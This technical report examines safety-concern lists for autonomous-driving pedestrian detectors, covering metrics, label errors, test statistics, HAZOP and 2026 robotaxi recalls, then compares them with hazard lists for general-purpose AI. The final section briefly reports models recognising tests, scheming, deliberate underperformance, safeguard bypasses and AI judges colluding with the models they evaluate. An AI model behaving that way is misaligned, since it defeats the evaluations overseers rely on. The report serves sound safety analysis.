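The ranking of the networks mostly stayed the same, but some design decisions would have changed. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as an extra task added 3.2 points on the original nuScenes split but nothing on a geographic split of Argoverse 2.

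These results justify separating training and test data by place for mapping. They are weaker evidence for doing so with pedestrian detectors, because the original splits were designed for moving objects and prevent the same vehicle from appearing in the same position in both sets. The right split also depends on the ODD. A robotaxi that stays on a few streets will drive through places it was trained on, so it is realistic for its test data to include some of them. But a network that has memorized the roads might still output the old lanes after roadworks.

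### Metrics that take danger into account

CityPersons is a set of street images commonly used to test pedestrian detectors. Researchers usually report results on its "reasonable" subset, which contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025, written in 2022) shows that this rule can exclude a person standing directly in front of the car. The paper also collects published results for several detectors. The figures below are miss rates averaged over nine levels of false alarms, and lower is better.

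| Detector | "Reasonable" subset | People less than 65% visible |
|---|---|---|
| F2DNet | 8.7% | 32.6% |
| BGCNet | 8.8% | 43.9% |
| APD | 8.8% | 46.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 9.2% | 36.9% |
| CSP | 11.0% | 49.3% |

Cascade R-CNN performs worse than BGCNet and APD on the usual subset but clearly better on people who are largely hidden. Visibility is still only a rough guide to danger, since a half-hidden person may be far away.

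Feifel and colleagues therefore defined a group of clearly visible people close enough to matter for emergency braking. At 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) on a slippery road with a friction coefficient μ of 0.3, the braking distance is

v² / (2μg) = 8.33² / (2 × 0.3 × 9.81) ≈ 12 m

The 22-metre total includes 4 metres for a processing time of 0.4 seconds, a 2-metre margin and 4 metres from the rear axle to the front of the car. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high in these images. The limit applies to one speed only. At 50 km/h, the same calculation gives 45 metres, and the person would be about half as high. The paper also separates false detections unrelated to any pedestrian from duplicate boxes around a real one, because the first kind disturbs driving more.

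Their experiment covers 44 detectors, but they selected the best version of each by its score on the validation images also used for the evaluation. This is a form of the leakage described as a concern in the Bosch lists, and it probably makes the scores somewhat too good.

Engineers at Bosch have worked on the same problem since 2021. In *From Evaluation to Verification*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues used a simulated town to measure how much the pixels a network labelled as pedestrian overlapped with the true pedestrian pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell steadily with distance, so a single average described both near and far pedestrians poorly. The researchers instead measured the greatest distance up to which every pedestrian in the test reached a minimum overlap. This was 33 metres for an overlap of 0.5 and 54 metres for 0.15. Engineers can compare these figures with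 a braking distance.

*Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2022) also took movement into account, using real street recordings to calculate how soon the car and each pedestrian could collide in the worst case. This time-to-collision measure identified dangerous encounters in which the detector failed, even after a tracker had processed its output. The method found significantly different numbers of critical scenarios for two networks with comparable ordinary scores.

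Danger can also be part of training. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, gave each pedestrian a danger score κ from 0 to 1. Two thirds of it depends on the worst-case time to collision and one third on distance. They inserted κ into the focal loss, a common loss function that gives less weight to examples the network already handles well:

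L = −α · (1 − p)^(γ − κ) · log p

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, α is a constant weight, and γ is usually 2. For a pedestrian with p = 0.5, raising κ from 0 to 1 doubles the loss.

The loss was tested with two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, on front-camera images from nuScenes. A pedestrian counted as critical if they were within 20 metres and a collision was possible within 1.7 seconds. Only 159 pedestrians in the validation set, about 2%, were critical. The last column of the table shows the published detection rates multiplied by 159. The ordinary score is average precision, with a box counted as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

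| Detector | Loss | Ordinary score | Critical pedestrians detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Standard, γ = 2 | 0.441 | 140 |
| RetinaNet | γ = 1 for everyone | 0.429 | 143 |
| RetinaNet | With danger score | 0.440 | 144 |
| FCOS | Standard, γ = 2 | 0.476 | 146 |
| FCOS | γ = 1 for everyone | 0.457 | 132 |
| FCOS | With danger score | 0.474 | 151 |

A team would pick the standard loss for both detectors if it chose by the ordinary score, but the danger score if it chose by the number of critical pedestrians missed. The choice of metric can also change which network ranks higher. FCOS with γ = 1 has a better ordinary score than any version of RetinaNet, yet it misses the largest number of critical pedestrians, 27 out of 159.

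The evidence that the new loss itself helps is weaker. With it, RetinaNet found four more critical pedestrians and FCOS found five more. Even in the most favourable case, where the new loss missed none of the pedestrians found before, two equally good losses would give four changes out of four in favour of the new one by chance once in 16 tries, and five out of five once in 32. The improvement in both detectors counts in its favour, but some of the 159 pedestrians may be the same person in successive images. The detection rate for non-critical pedestrians fell slightly, by 0.8 percentage points for RetinaNet and 0.5 for FCOS. A simpler version that used only distance detected as many critical pedestrians as the full danger score.

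Researchers are still proposing new metrics. *EPSM* (2025) combines how critical an encounter is with how severe a collision would be if the network missed the object. Its severity model is based on data from many real pedestrian accidents. It also evaluates object and lane detection together, whereas an earlier safety metric for lanes did not account for other road users.

### Labels: errors found, benefit unmeasured

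Some of these experiments revealed label errors by accident. In the simulator study by Lyssenko and colleagues, the network seemed to do very badly on one pedestrian about 52 metres away, but it had in fact detected the person. The simulator could not outline individual people, so the researchers had calculated the boxes themselves, and one box was too wide and contained two pedestrians at very different distances. A metric based on the worst pedestrian in the test is especially sensitive to such mistakes, because a single wrong label can determine the result.

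Lyssenko and colleagues found a similar problem in nuScenes in their 2024 study. The data set has only three-dimensional boxes, and projecting them onto the front camera's image can produce a box for a person whom only a side camera can see. They removed every box whose centre lay outside the front camera's 70-degree field of view from both training and evaluation, but did not measure how much this changed the scores. Three wrong labels among the 159 critical pedestrians would shift the detection rate by 1.9 percentage points, compared with gains of 2.5 and 3.2 points from the new loss.

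Missing labels are harder to notice, because the test has no record of the person. If annotators omitted a share u of all pedestrians, and the network misses a share q of those, its true miss rate is

m_true = (1 − u) · m_measured + u · q

Suppose the measured miss rate is 5% and the annotators overlooked 4% of pedestrians. If the network learned from similar labels and also misses all of those pedestrians, the true miss rate is 8.8%.

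To measure the benefit of correcting labels, developers would need to train one network on the original labels and another on the corrected labels, then test both on the same corrected test set. If they correct the training and test labels together and report only the new score, nobody can tell whether the network improved or only the measurement changed. Schnitzer and colleagues require adding deliberate label errors and recording the change in performance, which would provide part of this information.

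### How many kilometres a rare failure demands

The 159 critical pedestrians come from a validation set of 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 50 minutes of driving. Even a detector that found all 159 would have shown little about rare failures. A perfect result in n independent trials shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1.9% for 159 pedestrians. In the simulator study, the network missed nobody within a certain distance, but the whole test set had 1,196 pedestrians, so this result supports a bound of 0.25% at best. FCOS with the danger score missed 8 of the 159 pedestrians, and its true miss rate could be as high as about 9%.

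The same rule applies to distance. If dangerous failures happen at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−λd), and a car has to drive about 3/λ kilometres without a dangerous failure to show that the rate is below λ. The table assumes a fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 50 km/h.

| Target: at most one dangerous failure in | Kilometres without failure | Time for 100 cars |
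|---|---|---|
| 1 million km | 3 million | 25 days |
| 10 million km | 30 million | 250 days |
| 100 million km | 300 million | 6.8 years |

If one failure occurs during the test, the distance required in the last row rises to about 474 million kilometres. Strictly, the result applies only to the software version that drove the distance. The 2020 list recommends updating the network with new data from the road, and each update would need fresh evidence or an argument that the old evidence still applies.

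Engineers can reduce the number of test kilometres by testing dangerous encounters directly. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every 1,000 kilometres. A target of one failure in 100 million kilometres then allows one miss in 100,000 such encounters, and engineers need 300,000 recorded or simulated encounters without a miss to show that the car meets it. The result holds only if the test encounters resemble those on the road.

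Redundancy can reduce the number of test encounters needed much further if the networks fail independently. A camera network and a lidar network could then each miss one encounter in 316, because 1/316 squared is about 1/100,000. About 950 encounters without a miss would be enough to test each network. But fog or an unusual pose can make both miss at once, and showing directly that joint misses are rare enough again takes 300,000 encounters.

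### From a better score to a lower risk

Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure multiplied by severity, but a car's risk from missed objects also depends on the rest of the vehicle. For encounters of type k, it can be written as

risk = Σₖ fₖ · mₖ · cₖ · sₖ

where fₖ is how often the encounter occurs, mₖ the chance that the network misses the object, cₖ the chance that nothing else in the car compensates, and sₖ the severity of the harm. A benchmark measures an average of mₖ over whatever mix of encounters the data set contains.

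Reducing mₖ lowers the risk only if the other factors stay the same. Suppose a camera network misses 100 dangerous pedestrians in 100,000 encounters and the radar detects 90 of them, so the car overlooks 10. New training halves the network's misses to 50. If the radar would have detected all 50 of the recovered pedestrians anyway, the car still overlooks 10, so the risk is unchanged even though the benchmark score is much better.

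False alarms can also cancel a gain. FCOS with the danger score had the best detection rate for critical pedestrians, but its overall precision was 0.32, so about two in three boxes were wrong. Developers would have to filter these out before the car could act on the detector's output, which would add delay or remove some correct detections. Uber's one-second delay before braking in Tempe was a precaution against false alarms. A team might also use a better detector to justify driving faster, which would make the remaining errors more severe.

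The results may not carry over to newer networks either, since RetinaNet and FCOS date from 2017 and 2019. A current network may already detect the pedestrians that the new loss recovered, or it may miss different ones.

A more direct test would run the same dangerous scenes through the complete driving software, with and without one mitigation, and count collisions and unnecessary stops. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash was close to this, but it combined several changes. Testing each change separately, and on many scenes besides the original crash, would have given an estimate of its contribution.

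## How the lists were made and whether they are complete

Engineers can test a mitigation only for a weakness that somebody has noticed, so a weakness missing from a project's list will probably be neither mitigated nor measured. Which weaknesses a list omits depends partly on how its authors compiled it.

### Theory, review, literature and committees

Willers and colleagues based the nine Bosch concerns on statistical learning theory and their own experience. Several of the concerns are ways in which the training data, test data and road scenes can fail to be independent samples from one distribution. Engineers can expect these problems in any trained network, including future ones.

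Brittleness was instead listed because many researchers had observed it in experiments. Someone reasoning only from the theory could easily have left it out, and the list may also lack other weaknesses that experiments have not yet revealed.

Abrecht and colleagues revised the list through discussions with specialists in automated driving and AI safety. Reviewers can easily spot an item that is too broad, and splitting the first concern into four was probably the most useful result. They are less likely to think of a concern that is missing, because people tend to react to the text in front of them. Twelve of the fourteen concerns come from the original nine, which could mean that the first list was nearly right or that it limited what the reviewers thought of.

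Others can repeat a literature search, such as the one by Adler and colleagues, but it finds only what researchers have chosen to publish. Adversarial attacks have attracted a great many papers, while the way annotators treat half-hidden pedestrians may interest few researchers, however much it matters in a car. Schnitzer and colleagues also start from published lists, but have experts adapt them to a particular system.

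Standards committees have members from many companies and countries, which should reduce the influence of any one employer's experience. A committee approves a text when enough members accept it, which can happen without a systematic search for omissions. Outsiders usually can't see which items the members discussed and dropped.

### Guide words

The most systematic method is hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. Engineers divide a system into parts, describe each part by its parameters, and combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". Experts then ask what each combination could mean and what harm could follow.

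*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to computer vision in general. Willers and colleagues recommended its catalogue for tests of predictable problems. It models vision as a flow of information and defines a hazard as anything that causes a loss of information along the way. The model has seven parts: the light source, the medium the light passes through (such as air), the objects it strikes, the interactions between those objects, the camera's optics, the camera's electronics, and the algorithm that processes the image.

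One entry reads as follows:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part of the model | Light source |
| Parameter | Intensity |
| Guide word | More |
| Meaning | The light source shines more strongly than expected |
| Consequence | Too much light in the scene |
| Hazard | Lit objects are overexposed |

For a car, one guide word could lead to low sun on a white van, whose edges disappear because the pixels have reached their maximum value. Other guide words applied to the light source lead to different problems. For example, "temporal periodic" suggests a lamp that flickers 50 times a second.

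The analysis combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words, giving 884 combinations. Some had no sensible meaning and others had several, so the list came to 947 entries. At least three researchers worked on each part of the model and then compared their results. According to a short account by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine experts a year. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* reports that the checklist has since grown to over 1,000 entries.

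Six experts tested the list on stereo vision, which estimates distance from a pair of images. They judged 289 entries relevant and looked for them in three public data sets. KITTI, which consists of road scenes, contained the most, but only 76 (26%). Many effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several light sources acting together were missing from all three.

The researchers then marked the image regions where they had found hazards and ran six stereo algorithms. The share of wrong pixels was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the marked regions as in the whole image. KITTI's figures are the least reliable because its reference distances come from a laser scanner, which the same reflections and dark surfaces also disturb. As a result, only 37% of the pixels in the marked regions had a reference value.

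This is good evidence that the listed hazards are real, but it doesn't show whether the list is complete. To test completeness, the researchers would have had to start from the algorithms' errors and count those outside every marked region. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017) came a little closer, with nine algorithms and five data sets, and found that frames with hazards tended to be the difficult ones. Difficult frames without a listed hazard would weaken that correlation, but the correlation doesn't measure how many there were.

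A guide-word analysis makes its omissions easier to find, because a reviewer can ask why the experts left any given combination empty. This works only for problems the model covers. Its seven parts describe a camera and an algorithm in use, not how developers produced the algorithm, so bad labels and leakage have no natural place in it. Someone could extend the model to the data. "Part of", applied to the labels, would then suggest annotators who leave out half-hidden people, and "as well as", applied to the test set, would suggest frames that are also in the training set.

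The entries also mostly describe single deviations, although hazards can combine, and 947 entries make 447,931 possible pairs.

### What "complete" could mean

No list can be complete if it has to contain every individual cause of error. Zendel and colleagues calculate that even a small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels can take about 10^739,811 different forms. They propose grouping images into classes that are equally difficult and testing one example from each. They concede that such classes are hard to define, since nobody can write down mathematically which images show a tree.

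A list could instead cover every class of cause. Sämann and colleagues claimed something like this when they called their five "lacks" (generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency) comprehensive. Several items on other lists are possible counterexamples. Leakage and misleading metrics are weak ones, because they distort what engineers know about a network and aren't weaknesses of the network itself.

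Bad labels are harder to fit into the list. A network that has learned from its labels to ignore half-hidden pedestrians may have generalised well, but from labels that were wrong. Sämann and colleagues mention poor development data as a cause, but none of their five insufficiencies describes the result, just as none describes the clearly visible pedestrian missed in an undisturbed image.

The list would be complete if "lack of generalisation" covered every wrong answer on a new image, but it would then no longer help an engineer decide where to look. In general, broader classes make a list easier to complete but less useful.

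ISO 21448 points to a third meaning of completeness, which is the most useful for engineers. A list is complete enough if the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from scenarios nobody has thought of. A list with gaps could therefore be adequate if failures of any origin turn out to be rare enough, while a team whose list covers everything could still build a dangerous car because its mitigations are weak. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the vehicle and where it drives, so no one can determine it from the list alone.

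Schnitzer and colleagues call a comprehensive list the foundation of their method because their safety argument consists largely of demonstrating the absence of each concern. They also tell users to add new concerns as people discover them. These statements are consistent only if "comprehensive" means comprehensive for one system at one date, in which case the safety case should include that date.

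### Estimating the number of missing items

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked ones in a second. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, gives a number of hazards. If one list has n₁ items, another has n₂, and m items are on both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two lists have 14 and 10 items and share 7. The second list then contains half of the first list's items. If it also contains half of all items, the total is 20. Together the two lists have 17 different items, so about three are missing from both.

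The calculation assumes that the second group's chance of finding an item doesn't depend on whether the first group found it. This is false if the second group has read the first list. Suppose there are really 40 items. Two independent groups would share 3.5 on average. But if the second group copied seven items and added three of its own, the estimate would still be 20, half the true number.

All nine concerns in Bosch's 2020 list recur among the twelve in the KI Absicherung catalogue. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of shared concerns gives an estimated total of 9 × 12 / 9 = 12. This equals the length of the longer list, so the estimate is that no concerns are missing from it. The estimate would be the same however many concerns both groups had overlooked.

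Lists by groups that never read each other's work can produce the same error on a smaller scale, because people who work with cameras all know about fog and glare but rarely think of obscure weaknesses. The lists therefore share the obvious items, which raises m and makes the estimated total too low. The estimate is more of a minimum than a best guess.

Even the minimum depends on how people match the items. "Lack of generalisation" corresponds to about four of the 2024 Bosch concerns, which could count as one match or four. With lists of 14 and 10 items, five matches give an estimated total of 28 and eight give 17.5. The calculation would work better if two teams analysed the same detector separately, with an agreed definition of an item. The CV-HAZOP experts did roughly this, though an estimate from their overlap would cover only hazards that their model and guide words could reveal.

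### A robotaxi in heavy smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty driverless car belonging to Zoox, a US robotaxi company, came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. It drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it backwards out of the way. The firefighters had not put out traffic cones before the car arrived. Nobody was injured.

Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the company wrote that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". This describes a failure that is at least partly one of perception. The field for the cause of the defect is blank, and the company didn't disclose whether a neural network was involved.

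All the driving lists have an item that could fit, as does CV-HAZOP.

| List | Possible items | Would it point an engineer to smoke? |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch 2024 | Insufficient coverage, brittleness, rare cases | Only if the engineer thought of smoke |
| Five "lacks" | Generalisation, robustness | Only if the engineer thought of smoke |
| Tampere | Incomplete or inadequate data set | Only if the engineer thought of smoke |
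| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Complex environment, vague specification | Only if the engineer thought of smoke |
| CV-HAZOP | Medium: transparency, particles | Very probably |

In CV-HAZOP, applying the guide word "More" to the particles in the air leads almost directly to smoke. But CV-HAZOP treats the medium as something that hides objects, and at a fire the smoke is also a warning. A car might track every visible object correctly and still fail to conclude that it should stay away. The 2024 Bosch list includes the gap between intention and specification, which could cover that failure. That gap may not explain the Zoox case, though. Zoox described its update as improving an "existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke, so its developers had apparently thought of the problem but underestimated it.

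The item on rare cases could even have misled them. Zoox said it had experienced no other event of this kind. In July 2026, however, NHTSA told developers in a letter that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to deal with them a functional insufficiency, the term used in ISO 21448. Its accompanying press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, described a pattern of driverless cars failing to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or cones. A fleet of about a hundred cars is too small to show how often such scenes occur in a city, whereas the regulator could draw on incidents from the whole industry.

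Other recalls involve parts of the car that the lists don't cover. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox described a car that could move off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. The filing refers to a loss of tracking, which may originate in the network or, as in the Tempe crash, in the software that follows objects over time. In November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued a recall after one of its cars followed a police officer's directions, had its view of the officer blocked, and then collided. A better detector wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the car needed to remember an instruction from someone it could no longer see.

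Waymo's other recalls suggest that it is sometimes easier to name a problem than to fix it. The company recalled its cars in November because they could enter closed freeway lanes. It had already recalled them earlier in the year for entering freeway construction zones, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. US investigators are also examining why its cars passed stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had installed a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. These filings don't establish that perception was at fault, but Waymo knew about the hazard in both cases, so a longer list would not have helped.

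### Checking a list against failures

Smajić (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, came closest to testing a list as a whole. In this master's thesis, written with Volkswagen during the KI Absicherung project, he took 17 factors from the literature that might make detectors fail, added four of his own, and plotted each against the performance of six detectors, using the project's synthetic images and real street scenes from CityPersons.

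Sixteen of the 21 factors limited performance, including fog, distance and how much of the person was hidden. The other five were contrast, contrast with the background, overall brightness, lens flare and vignetting (darkening towards the edges of the image). So a list can also contain items that matter less than expected. However, Smajić judged the graphs by eye, and simulated lens flare may be milder than the real thing. The test covered only conditions that somebody had already proposed.

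None of the works discussed here checked a list against failures on public roads. In principle, engineers could do this by counting how many recall and accident reports fit no item on the list. If 30 reports all fitted, up to about 10% of future ones could still fall outside the list, by the same 3/n rule that applies to tests without a failure. That estimate assumes the 30 were a random sample, which recalls are not. The engineers would also have to write down in advance which tests each item would lead them to run, since almost any failure fits "insufficient coverage" afterwards. They would have to guess the cause where the company left it blank, as in the report on the smoke.

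## What the driving lists offer to hazard lists for general-purpose AI models

A perception network has one task, but general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, write code, answer medical questions and operate software. Regulators and researchers also publish lists of what can go wrong with these models, including a current one from the European Union and another from an international group of experts.

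### What the two lists contain

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute copy) covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks, starting from broad types such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. They have a list of 37 possible sources of risk to help them.

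| Group of sources | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (what a model can do) | 14 | Attacking computer systems, planning far ahead, evading human oversight |
| Propensities (what a model tends to do) | 10 | Inventing information, resisting changes to its goals, discriminating |
| Affordances and context (what the surroundings allow) | 13 | Access to tools, number of users, weak security around the model |

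None of the 37 items is a fault in the training data, the labels or the training objective, though some, such as discriminatory bias and misalignment with human intent, can result from such faults. The drafters mention training data elsewhere, as something to filter and check for tampering. By contrast, the 2024 Bosch list has a whole category for data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, sorts eight risks into three groups.

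| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability problems, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on the labour market, risks to human autonomy |

The risks are grouped by how harm arises, but they are of different kinds. A cyberattack is something people do with a model, a reliability problem is a weakness of the model, and job losses can follow from a model that works perfectly. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for risks that result from widespread use, while in the EU list it means large-scale risks from the most capable models. Loss of control is therefore a malfunction in the first list and a systemic risk in the second.

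The closest match to the driving lists is Bengio and colleagues' table of documented reliability problems. It includes "out-of-distribution failure", such as when a model misclassifies images because the lighting or background has changed. The Bosch engineers would look for the cause of such an error in brittleness, data coverage or domain mismatch. The table also includes "hallucination", meaning invented information, which is a symptom because it is a wrong output.

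### Comparing one item from each side

Several authors have applied ideas from safety engineering to general-purpose AI. *AI Hazard Management* extends the idea behind ISO 21448 from cars to AI systems in general. It defines AI hazards as the underlying causes that keep a system from maintaining its intended functionality, which is close to the Bosch definition of a safety concern. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies an existing hazard analysis method to the most advanced models. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), of the University of York, compare the two fields as a whole in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. A search found no publication that compares the driving lists with the general-purpose lists item by item, so the comparison below is this report's own. It uses poor labels from the 2024 Bosch list and cyber offence from the EU Code.

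| Point | Poor labels in a pedestrian detector | Cyber offence with a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | The roads, weather and traffic in the ODD | Any request a user makes |
| Chain from cause to harm | Annotators omit half-hidden people, the network learns to ignore them, one steps out, the car doesn't brake | Each company must write its own scenarios |
| Problems separate from mitigations | Largely | Largely, but some sources are missing mitigations |
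| Pairing with evidence | Labelling guidelines in the 2020 table, benefit unmeasured | No pairing, but companies must test the mitigations they rely on |

The Code covers models and not the products built with them, though signatories should take foreseeable surrounding software into account. Each signatory describes how it expects people to use the model and how the model should behave, including the topics on which it should refuse to help. This description states the signatory's intent, but unlike a car's operational design domain (ODD), it doesn't limit the inputs the system may receive.

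**Chain from cause to harm.** The Code requires companies to model how a risk could become real and to estimate its probability and severity. Each company has to work out the links in the chain itself, as under ISO/PAS 8800. The closest thing to a published chain is Bengio and colleagues' account of loss of control, in which a model must have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The opportunity resembles a triggering condition in ISO 21448, but the capability has no counterpart there, because that standard's chain begins with something the system does badly.

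The Code lists eight example mitigations, such as filtering outputs and limiting who gets access, separately from its sources of risk. But three of those sources describe weak or missing mitigations, as does the Bosch concern about unreliable confidence. These three are poor infrastructure security, the level of human oversight, and how easily someone can remove the model's guardrails (the built-in limits on what it will do).

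The drafters don't say which mitigation suits which risk, but they require companies to test whether the mitigations behind a release decision work as planned, whether people have got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The 2020 Bosch table had no such requirement. There is less evidence for choosing mitigations. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports how 76 experts rated 27 measures. The three that stood out were sharing incident reports and security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The ratings are opinions rather than measurements, and all three measures help people find problems without changing the model.

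### The case for borrowing the causal chain

Deception appears in the Code as a capability, an example of a harmful propensity, a possible origin of loss of control, and a means of harmful manipulation. A company could cite one reassuring test under all four and appear to have four protections. A causal chain would put the ability to deceive, the tendency to do so and the resulting harm at different links, and show that the same test supports several links.

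The chain also shows where each mitigation acts. The next table is a hypothetical chain for cyber offence, with mitigations from the Code's examples.

| Link | Example | Mitigation at this link |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The training data contain many attack programs | Filtering the data |
| Capability | The model can write code that exploits a software flaw | None of its own |
| Propensity | The model answers requests whose purpose is disguised | Training it to refuse |
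| Trigger | An attacker presents the request as coursework | Giving access only to vetted users |
| Output | The model writes working attack code | Monitoring and filtering outputs |
| Harm | The attack shuts down a hospital's computers | Tools that help others defend themselves |

If thieves copy the model's weights, they can run it on their own computers, where neither the access rules nor the output filter applies, and they may be able to train the refusals away. That would leave only the first and last of the five mitigations against cyber offence. A team could not see this from a flat list. The Code requires companies to protect the weights, but a team that saw the chain would also know how much depends on that protection.

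The strongest support for borrowing from the driving lists comes from *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), also from York. It criticises the safety cases that researchers have sketched for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Most of these sketches justify a release by testing the finished model. The paper argues that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The driving lists fit this view because many of their items are problems developers can correct before a network exists.

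Feakins and colleagues also ask when a badly specified goal becomes a hazard. Some frontier safety cases cover only catastrophes, which one influential paper defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. That raises the question of whether the same flaw counts as a hazard when it does less damage. In a causal chain, the flaw is a cause however severe the outcome, and severity is assessed only at the last link. A company could then use small failures to learn what causes large ones.

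Their own example traces a model's ability to help with biological or nuclear weapons back to its training data, which are too vast to clean completely. Developers train the model on human feedback to refuse such requests, and add further safety training because the first step is imperfect. Someone must own the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. Training on human feedback may also make the model more likely to flatter its users, so the risk owner has to accept that side effect too.

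Feakins and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, but they call weapons-related capabilities a hazardous event. By their own definitions, a capability is a hazard. The distinction matters for estimating risk because an event has a frequency and a capability doesn't. Writing out the chain from hazard to harm would have required them to name the event, such as a model giving a particular person usable instructions.

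### The case against

#### No fixed domain

McDermid and colleagues classify distribution shift as a general means of causing failures, not as a specific failure. To make it specific, they imagine a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany. Because the car has an operational design domain (ODD), engineers can answer whether the road signs differ, whether identical signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, which affects how far away the car can detect them.

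McDermid and colleagues point out that without such a scope, it is hard to say what a system is deviating from. Even a component as simple as an electric car motor, which has far fewer possible uses than a language model, is difficult to analyse apart from its use. One of these researchers advised on a motor that a manufacturer might fit singly on the rear axle, in pairs at the back, or at every wheel, and found it harder to cover all these arrangements than one actual design.

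The objection is weaker when a company builds a specific product on a general-purpose model, for example a planner for ship voyages. The product has a domain, so its developers could adapt a driving list to it. McDermid and colleagues want the model's maker to supply these developers with known types of deviation. They suggest adapting HAZOP, whose guide words already support a catalogue of hazards for computer vision. For a medical assistant, the guide word "omission" might suggest an answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, and "other than" might suggest advice about the wrong drug. McDermid and colleagues call this extension a research problem, and it would not help with people who use a chatbot directly for whatever they like.

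#### No ground-truth label

An annotator can mark a pedestrian in an image without knowing who will look at it. Some outputs of general-purpose models have equally clear answers, such as short factual questions. But whether a model should explain how a piece of malicious software works depends on who is asking. Let π be the share of people sending a given request who intend harm, H the average harm from answering one of them, and B the average benefit from answering anyone else. Refusing is better only if

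π · H > (1 − π) · B

If one sender in 10,000 is malicious, the harm has to be at least 9,999 times the benefit to justify refusing. The text of the request contains neither the share of malicious senders nor the size of the harm, so an annotator can't use it to label the answer right or wrong. Measures that depend on correct labels, such as a miss rate or calibration error, therefore have no firm basis. A company can write a policy and measure how often the model departs from it, but an error in the policy wouldn't show up in the score, just as missed detections of half-hidden pedestrians wouldn't if every annotator had left those pedestrians out.

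#### An opponent

Apart from the attacker with a sticker, the triggers in the driving lists, such as fog, occur regardless of whether they cause harm, so engineers can treat them as random. The 3/n rule for tests without a failure depends on this assumption. After 3,000 such tests, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If it were exactly 1 in 1,000, an attacker who made 3,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and could then reuse the request that worked.

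A partial mitigation can also help less against an opponent. Suppose there are ten ways to get past a safeguard, each of which works 5% of the time, and developers halve the success rate of nine. If triggers arrived at random and equally often, the average success rate would fall from 5% to 2.75%. An attacker who knows the ten ways will choose the one that developers left alone and still succeed 5% of the time.

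McDermid and colleagues note that attacks on the safeguards of general-purpose models had success rates in the tens of percent in evaluations, while conventional safety targets can allow at most one failure per million hours. They add that judging whether such a success rate is acceptable requires knowing the context of use.

A general-purpose model may undermine its own evaluation by behaving differently when it recognises a test, which a perception network doesn't do. Bengio and colleagues report that models have distinguished tests from real use more often since January 2025, which could hide dangerous capabilities. Feakins and colleagues cite a result by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, in which a training method reduced scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals) from over 10% to under 1%. Some of that improvement could come from models recognising the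 test. The EU Code requires evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for instance by deliberately performing badly.

Shared failures also weaken redundancy, the usual safeguard against an unreliable component in a car. One proposed safety argument for very capable models relies on another AI system to judge whether a model is safe. McDermid and colleagues consider this argument especially prone to shared failures, as with two perception networks trained on the same data, unless the judge is a different model with different training data. The two models could also cooperate with each other, a danger with no equivalent in camera and lidar networks that both fail in fog.

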